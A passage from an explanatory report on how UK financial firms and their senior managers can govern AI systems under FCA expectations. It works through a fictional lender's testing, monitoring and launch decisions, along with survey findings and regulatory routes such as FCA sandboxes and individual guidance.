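Another option is to reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. If managers whose systems met a recognised standard had received a further 30% reduction, TSB's former chief information officer would have paid about £57,000 instead of £81,620, had he qualified. Regulators already adjust fines for mitigating factors, so they could adopt this without Parliament. It would not reassure a manager who mainly fears the published finding. Its advantage over a full defence is that the regulator would still decide the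 case and publish its reasons. There are few cases so far, and a safe harbour that kept disputes from starting would not add to them.

The Champions' proposal for shared supplier certificates is more modest still and takes nothing from customers. Its most serious risk is that certificates go out of date, but a rule that they lapse when the model changes would deal with that. This kind of recognition could come first, while a presumption for managers should wait until assessors have applied a standard for a few years and the FCA has seen how often certified systems fail.

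Regulators could also protect managers who report faults honestly. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found that among US companies that had to correct their accounts, lawsuits and management departures were more likely at those that had earlier admitted weak controls than at those that had not. Managers who realise this will disclose less. The FCA could promise not to pursue a manager over an AI fault that she reported promptly, provided she stopped the system, the firm remedied any harm to customers and she had not ignored earlier warnings.

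Rathi's remark about failures "that are not dealt with" already suggests this approach, and a written policy would let managers rely on it. It would also help the Champions' plan for an anonymous, industry-wide record of AI incidents and near-misses, which will have few entries if each one could lead to a case against somebody. The people who set pass marks for a standard will need that record, because they currently know very little about how often these systems go wrong.

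## How can a firm proceed while no standard is recognised?

Firms are already using AI without a recognised standard. The fullest account of how they manage is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that answered, only 105 completed the long version, which had detailed questions about agents.

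DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that AI use rose from 75% of respondents in 2024 to 86%, but that the regulators warned against a direct comparison because the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Participation was voluntary, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), so firms that were proud of their AI may have been more likely to respond. Lewis Silkin report that ten respondents ran 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material, so large users also dominate the figures on systems.

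Among the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of these agents advise people. Some 46% of firms had agents that act by themselves within preset rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

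Accountability looks well organised on paper. Nearly all respondents have firm-wide policies, and 84% have a central forum for AI or model risk. Business leaders or executives are usually responsible for systems and their outputs. In the 2024 survey, 84% of firms had an accountable person for AI, though they often split the role among three or more people (Lewis Silkin, 2024).

Controls weaken after launch, when only around half of firms reported ongoing monitoring, periodic reviews or leakage testing. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500. These are the firms' own descriptions, so actual practice may be worse. For example, Tarnbrook could truthfully have reported "ongoing monitoring" in March 2026 because somebody looked at the refusal rate every month.

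IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports similar findings from a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these leaders, 42% said their bank had no defined kill switch for models that cross preset limits, and 19% had real-time monitoring for drift. The survey also found that 92% said their bank had at least one language model that operated, or had been developed, outside formal governance. SAS, which sells risk software, and Microsoft took part in the research, and both had a commercial interest in finding gaps.

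### What the FCA published in October 2026

The FCA's *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* came out on 19 October, a week before the survey. It draws on the FCA's contact with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, and it includes 20 short case studies. It applies even to tools that staff use only to support their own decisions.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the examples create no new requirements, and that the FCA calls them illustrative and non-exhaustive and leaves each firm to judge what is proportionate for each use. A supervisor could not treat a departure from them as a breach in itself, but they will probably still matter in practice. Before the examples came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray predicted that they would influence supervisors' questions and become a reference point for boards, lawyers and internal auditors.

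Jessica Rusu has said that the FCA will update the examples as the technology evolves, and it altered the page on 1 December, six weeks after publishing it. A firm that relies on an example should save a dated copy so that later readers can see what the page contained when the firm made its decision.

The publication has a section on senior managers and reasonable steps, the subject the Treasury Committee had asked about. According to Mondaq, the FCA thinks it good practice for senior managers to own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage onwards. They need not master the technical detail, but they must understand enough to oversee and challenge. The board should set the risk appetite and receive regular information on outcomes. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the expertise to question a system and the authority to intervene. These practices do not specify how many test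 cases a head of lending would need.

According to the National Law Review, staff at firms that organised governance only after deploying AI had no clear way to escalate a risk or challenge a decision, and the later fixes left gaps in accountability. One firm instead set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Tarnbrook had done part of this, since its head of lending signed an approval paper in June 2025, but nobody had decided what would happen when the analyst saw something odd.

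The FCA is sceptical about human oversight. Lewis Silkin report its concern that relying on manual review can create a false sense of comfort while the fault in the model remains. If staff keep having to rescue customers from the AI's mistakes, the FCA wants the firm to consider changing the AI or how it is used. At Tarnbrook, that would mean improving how the AI reads bank statements before hiring more reviewers.

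The case studies on suppliers are the most concrete. Some firms accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. One firm built its product around a single model and had to redesign the product when the model was retired. Another designed its service to avoid depending on one provider.

The FCA's calls for continuous, conditional assurance of agents and for reports of significant AI failures and near-misses come from Rusu's speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), which introduced the publication at a Bloomberg event. She said that "near-miss reporting for agentic AI is becoming a national security priority" and called it a regulatory priority too. Law firms' summaries of the speech give no threshold for "significant", so for now each firm has to set its own.

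The FCA also plans a "trusted framework" for AI agents in finance, covering their identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability. Mondaq's lawyers suggest that this could become an industry standard endorsed by the FCA. If so, the first recognised standard in this field might cover agents that make payments but not lenders' scoring models.

### Ten steps and what each would prove

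A firm can meanwhile do much of what a standard would require. The FCA has not prescribed the procedure below, but most of the steps correspond to its examples or to the factors it weighs when judging whether someone took reasonable steps.

| Step | Record to keep | What it could prove later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every use of AI | A dated register, including AI inside bought software | The firm knew what it was running |
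| 2. Assign each use to a named senior manager | The amended Statement of Responsibilities, with its start date | Who was responsible on any given day |
| 3. Rank the uses by harm and autonomy | The ranking, with a line of reasons for each use | The firm put its effort where customers had most to lose |
| 4. Choose criteria | The pass marks and the reasons for them, dated before any test | Nobody moved the pass mark to fit the result |
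| 5. Test before launch | The cases, the versions tested and every failure | What the firm knew, and could have known, at launch |
| 6. Have someone independent examine the result | The examiner's report and the firm's answer to each point | A person with no stake in the launch looked for what the builders had missed |
| 7. Record the manager's decision | One page on what she read, asked and decided, with any conditions | She weighed the evidence herself |
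| 8. Monitor against triggers | The list of triggers, and each alert with its time | How fast a fault could reach someone able to act |
| 9. Stop, fix and report | An incident log that includes near-misses; letters to customers and the regulator | She could stop the system in practice, and customers got a remedy |
| 10. Review the criteria on a set date | The old and new versions, with reasons for each change | The firm kept up with what others had learned |

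A firm has to set its criteria before testing. If it tests first and then decides what counts as good enough, it will nearly always pass, and the dates on its files will show that the criteria came later.

A firm should keep its records as the work goes on. Ropes & Gray advise firms to have an evidence pack ready for supervisors, including the inventory, approvals, minutes, risk assessments, supplier checks, test results, escalation routes and a log of repairs. A firm that waits until the FCA writes to it before assembling the pack may find that some of these records were never made.

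### Tarnbrook starts again

Suppose Tarnbrook, the fictional lender, adopts the procedure in the autumn of 2026, after Mr Pryce's complaint. The operations manager expects to list three uses of AI, all in lending: reading bank statements, scoring, and drafting explanations. She asks each department and supplier about their use of AI, checks the software invoices, and also finds a meeting transcriber, a coding assistant, a website chatbot, and a language model in the complaints software that sorts incoming emails. That model had put the two complaints that resembled Mr Pryce's in different queues, which helps to explain why nobody connected them.

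The head of lending takes responsibility for the three lending uses, and the chief executive, who is responsible for complaints, takes the email sorter. Both areas turn out to depend on the same AI developer's language model, so they agree that the operations manager will watch for changes to it and tell them both. Each amended Statement of Responsibilities names the AI and gives the date the new wording took effect. The extra line adds little to the head of lending's liability, but it prevents a later argument about who was responsible.

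Tarnbrook ranks each use of AI by how badly a mistake could hurt a customer and how likely a person is to catch it in time, regardless of the type of technology. Members of the AI Consortium complained in June that banks often class generative AI as high risk under the PRA's model risk principles, which makes it harder to keep controls proportionate. The transcriber and the statement reader both run on language models, but the transcriber's mistakes are usually no worse than a misspelt name in the minutes.

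The ranking also has to reflect what people do in practice. A human reviews Tarnbrook's refusals, but its planted-error test showed that reviewers miss most of the AI's real mistakes, so the firm ranks the refusals as if the AI made them alone. Hong Kong's securities regulator reached a similar view after surveying 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, a Chinese-language news report, the regulator wants controls to match an application's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output.

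The lending uses rank highest, the chatbot and the email sorter in the middle, and the transcriber and the coding assistant lowest. The coding assistant stays there only while an engineer reviews its code.

### Choosing a pass mark and defending it

Tarnbrook takes its headings, such as data quality, testing, oversight and suppliers, from published frameworks. A Legal 500 round-up mentions a newer source, a report on emerging good practice that UK Finance published in November with support from PwC. The firm has to set the numbers itself, and its head of lending decides that at most 3% of final refusals may be wrong, compared with about 4% now.

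She writes down why she chose 3%. A wrong refusal can send someone to a more expensive lender, so she wants fewer than the firm makes now. She rejected 1% because two experienced underwriters who rework the same files disagree on about 2% of them, and nobody could measure an error rate that low. An independent director questions the figure before any testing starts. A supervisor may still think 3% is too high, but will be able to see how she reached it and what she knew at the time.

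The lending AI has been live since 2025, so Tarnbrook can no longer test it before launch. Tarnbrook treats the system as unapproved, cuts the maximum loan back to £5,000 and puts the bank statement on the reviewer's screen. It states in the new papers that the review came after deployment. Backdating them would be far worse than admitting the late review, since an investigator who found one false date would doubt all the others.

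Reviewers who have the statement in front of them catch 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of refusals, about 1% of final refusals should now be wrong. To check, two underwriters rework 210 recent refusals and agree that two were wrong. This result is just enough to support an error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

Tarnbrook then pays a former underwriting manager from another lender and a data scientist for six days' work. They cannot give a formal assurance opinion, and their report lists only what they did and found. They repeat 40 of the 210 cases and get the same answers, but notice that the sample contains nobody who is paid weekly, because Tarnbrook stores those applications separately. The firm then tests 60 of these applications and finds no errors.

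The head of lending records her decision on one page. She lists the reports she read and the question she asked about weekly wages, and approves the system on conditions. If the language model, the prompt, the scorer, the cut-off or the loan limit changes, her approval lapses until somebody reruns the tests. A lender can put Rusu's "conditional" assurance into effect in this way without waiting for the FCA to define it.

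### The system that Tarnbrook did not launch

The same supplier offers an agent for borrowers who have fallen behind. It would message them, ask about their circumstances and agree a repayment plan within limits that Tarnbrook sets. The head of lending is responsible for arrears too. Few firms in the regulators' survey expect to let agents approve customer outcomes. Being an exception would not in itself put Tarnbrook in breach, but a supervisor would ask why it was ready when others were not.

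She sets two criteria before testing. Underwriters must judge at least 95% of the agent's repayment plans affordable. The agent must also detect signs of illness, bereavement or serious distress as often as trained staff do, because under the Consumer Duty firms should take account of vulnerable customers.

The agent passes the affordability test, with three poor plans among 181. To test how it handles vulnerability, the team writes 300 practice conversations, each containing one sign of trouble, and gives them to both the agent and trained staff. Staff miss 6 and the agent misses 21, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Tarnbrook speaks to about 1,000 borrowers in arrears a month, and perhaps 100 of them mention a problem of this kind. The agent would miss about seven of them each month and staff would miss two, so with the agent Tarnbrook would press about 60 more people a year for money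 at a bad moment.

The supplier reasonably replies that its agent answers at midnight, never loses patience, and suits borrowers who are too embarrassed to telephone. It suggests sending the risky conversations to staff. But the independent examiners find that the agent does worst when a borrower mentions trouble in passing, late in an exchange about something else, so nobody could identify those conversations at the start.

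The head of lending decides not to launch. Her page records the result, the supplier's arguments, and that she would reconsider if a new version did as well as staff on fresh conversations written by Tarnbrook. She approves a narrower use, in which the AI summarises the borrower's account for the member of staff who makes the call.

This page may help her more than any approval on file, because a supervisor who sees that a manager has approved everything put before her will wonder whether she read it. But refusing is also safer for her than approving. The FCA is unlikely to investigate a lender for an agent it never used, and the borrowers who would have liked a plan at midnight do not know what they missed. Participants in the regulators' roundtables disagreed about whether firms' current level of caution was right. The Bank of England (2026) lists a shortage of AI skills and a wish to be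 able to demonstrate compliance comprehensively as possible reasons for that caution. Recording the benefits as carefully as the harms partly guards against refusing by habit.

### When a trigger goes off

For the lending AI, Tarnbrook writes a short list of triggers:

- the nightly rereading of 500 past applications changes by more than five figures, when two or three is normal;
- more than 38 people in a week appear to have a new job;
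- two customers make the same complaint within a month;
- the supplier announces a change, or stops answering questions.

Each trigger has a named person and a deadline. The supervisor on duty may pause the system without asking anyone, because a rule requiring the head of lending's permission would fail whenever she was unreachable.

One Tuesday night in December, 11 of the 500 readings change. The duty supervisor pauses the reader at 8.40 the next morning, before any reviewer has confirmed a refusal. For two days staff type in the figures from the statements. The 240 daily applications take five minutes each, or 20 hours of work a day, and three people from customer service help. The supplier then confirms that the developer updated its model that Tuesday. The new version reads most statements better but makes errors on one payroll company's layout. Tarnbrook adds a rule for that layout,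 reruns its tests and switches the reader back on.

Nobody received a wrong refusal, so this is a near-miss, and Tarnbrook has to decide whether to report it. The FCA's Principle 11 already requires a firm to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, and a two-day pause at one lender might not meet that threshold. But other lenders may rent the same language model and have no nightly test, so the head of lending sends the FCA a one-page account. It takes her an hour and shows that the alarm, the pause and the manual fallback all worked on a real fault.

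The log also shows that the repair took two days and three borrowed staff. Tarnbrook will have to revisit the plan if it later cuts its customer service team.

Tarnbrook schedules the review of its criteria for July 2027 because the regulators aim to publish the final Phase 2 rules on the SM&CR by the end of June. It keeps a copy of the old criteria when it replaces them. If the FCA looks into a refusal made in January 2027, it has to judge the head of lending by what was reasonable at the time, and she will need to show which criteria she was using.

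### Asking the FCA before launch

A firm that wants a regulator's view before it commits has three main ways to get one. One of these, the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting. According to the trade publication FOW (2026), it offers high-performance computing, enriched datasets and AI tools. Tarnbrook could have used it to test the collections agent without putting real borrowers at risk.

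AI Live Testing, which the FCA runs with the AI testing company Advai, is for firms ready to use a system with customers. According to *Live Updates*, a site that tracks regulatory announcements, firms need a mature proof of concept and must describe the model, its context and risks, its governance, the human oversight, the evaluation and the controls. A firm that has completed the first seven steps would already have a similar file, so the preparation is useful even if the firm does not get in.

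Many firms will not get a place in the FCA's AI testing. The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each, though it said it might take more. The first began in October 2025, and the second was due to start testing in April 2026, after applications closed on 2 March. Rusu told MPs in October 2026 that the FCA regulates around 50,000 firms and that applications to the AI Lab and the sandbox had risen by roughly 50% in a year. The FCA promised to publish an evaluation report at the end of the first round, which runs for about 12 months, and this should be of some use to firms that did not take part.

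The FCA offers support and oversight in Live Testing, but not approval, and a firm that took part would still be liable if its system later harmed customers. Its senior manager would gain evidence that she had sought informed criticism and, if she kept the notes, of how she had responded to each point. The firm would also show the FCA its weak spots, which a nervous manager may dislike. If she ignored a concern that FCA staff had raised, her position would be worse than if she had never applied.

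Individual guidance comes closest to protecting a firm. Any firm can write to the FCA and ask how a rule applies to its circumstances. Under chapter 9 of the FCA's Supervision manual, if a person follows current written guidance that the FCA gave them, in the circumstances it was meant for, the FCA will treat them as having complied with the part of the rule that the guidance covers.

The protection depends on whether the firm supplied all the relevant information, and it can lapse when circumstances change, which for an AI system may be at the next update. It does not bind the courts or take away customers' rights. The FCA is more likely to answer a precise question than a broad one such as "Are our controls adequate?" Tarnbrook would do better to ask whether a specified nightly test is an acceptable substitute for notice of changes to a language model when the supplier cannot promise that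 notice. The head of lending should ask in the same letter about the conduct rule that applies to her, because an answer about the firm's obligations may not cover it.

### What a small firm can leave out

The FCA's publication has a section for smaller firms in each of its three subject areas, and the National Law Review concludes that such firms can govern AI through targeted, scaled controls. In a separate review of good practice, the FCA also noted that governance, monitoring and testing should be proportionate to a firm's size and scale, according to Financial Institutions News. The regulators' survey is a poor guide to what is proportionate because so many of the systems it covers belong to a few large users.

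A lender with 12 staff might buy the same credit model as Tarnbrook, receive about 120 applications a month, or six each working day, and refuse 40 of them. Its chief executive would be responsible for almost everything.

She doesn't need an AI committee, and her register of AI uses can fit on one sheet of paper. She can sort the uses into two ranks, those that can harm a customer and those that can't. A transcriber or spelling tool needs no paperwork beyond its entry in the register.

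She can also drop most of the statistics. With 40 refusals a month, perhaps three would cite a new job, and an alarm set on so few cases would go off constantly or never. But someone other than the original reviewer can rework all 40 refusals from the documents in about ten hours, which Tarnbrook could not do with its 1,500. The stopping drill can be short, because processing a day's six applications by hand takes an hour and a half.

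Independent examination is harder to scale down, because in a firm of 12 the person who chose the model may also be the only one who understands it. Two small lenders could each send an underwriter to spend a day on the other's files. Lenders that share a supplier could also split the cost of testing its model. If the chief executive can arrange neither, she should say so in her decision and restrict what the model does.

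She could avoid much of the work by letting the model only approve loans and having staff decide every possible refusal from the documents, without seeing the score. She would still need to check a sample of the approvals, because unaffordable loans also do harm and mistaken approvals take longer to appear than mistaken refusals.

Whatever the firm's size, she should keep the rest: a named person for each use that can hurt a customer, a pass mark written down before the test, a dated decision with reasons, and a way for a customer to reach someone who can change the result. Together these might take her a few days a year. In a firm that small, she is probably also the person the FCA would ask about them.
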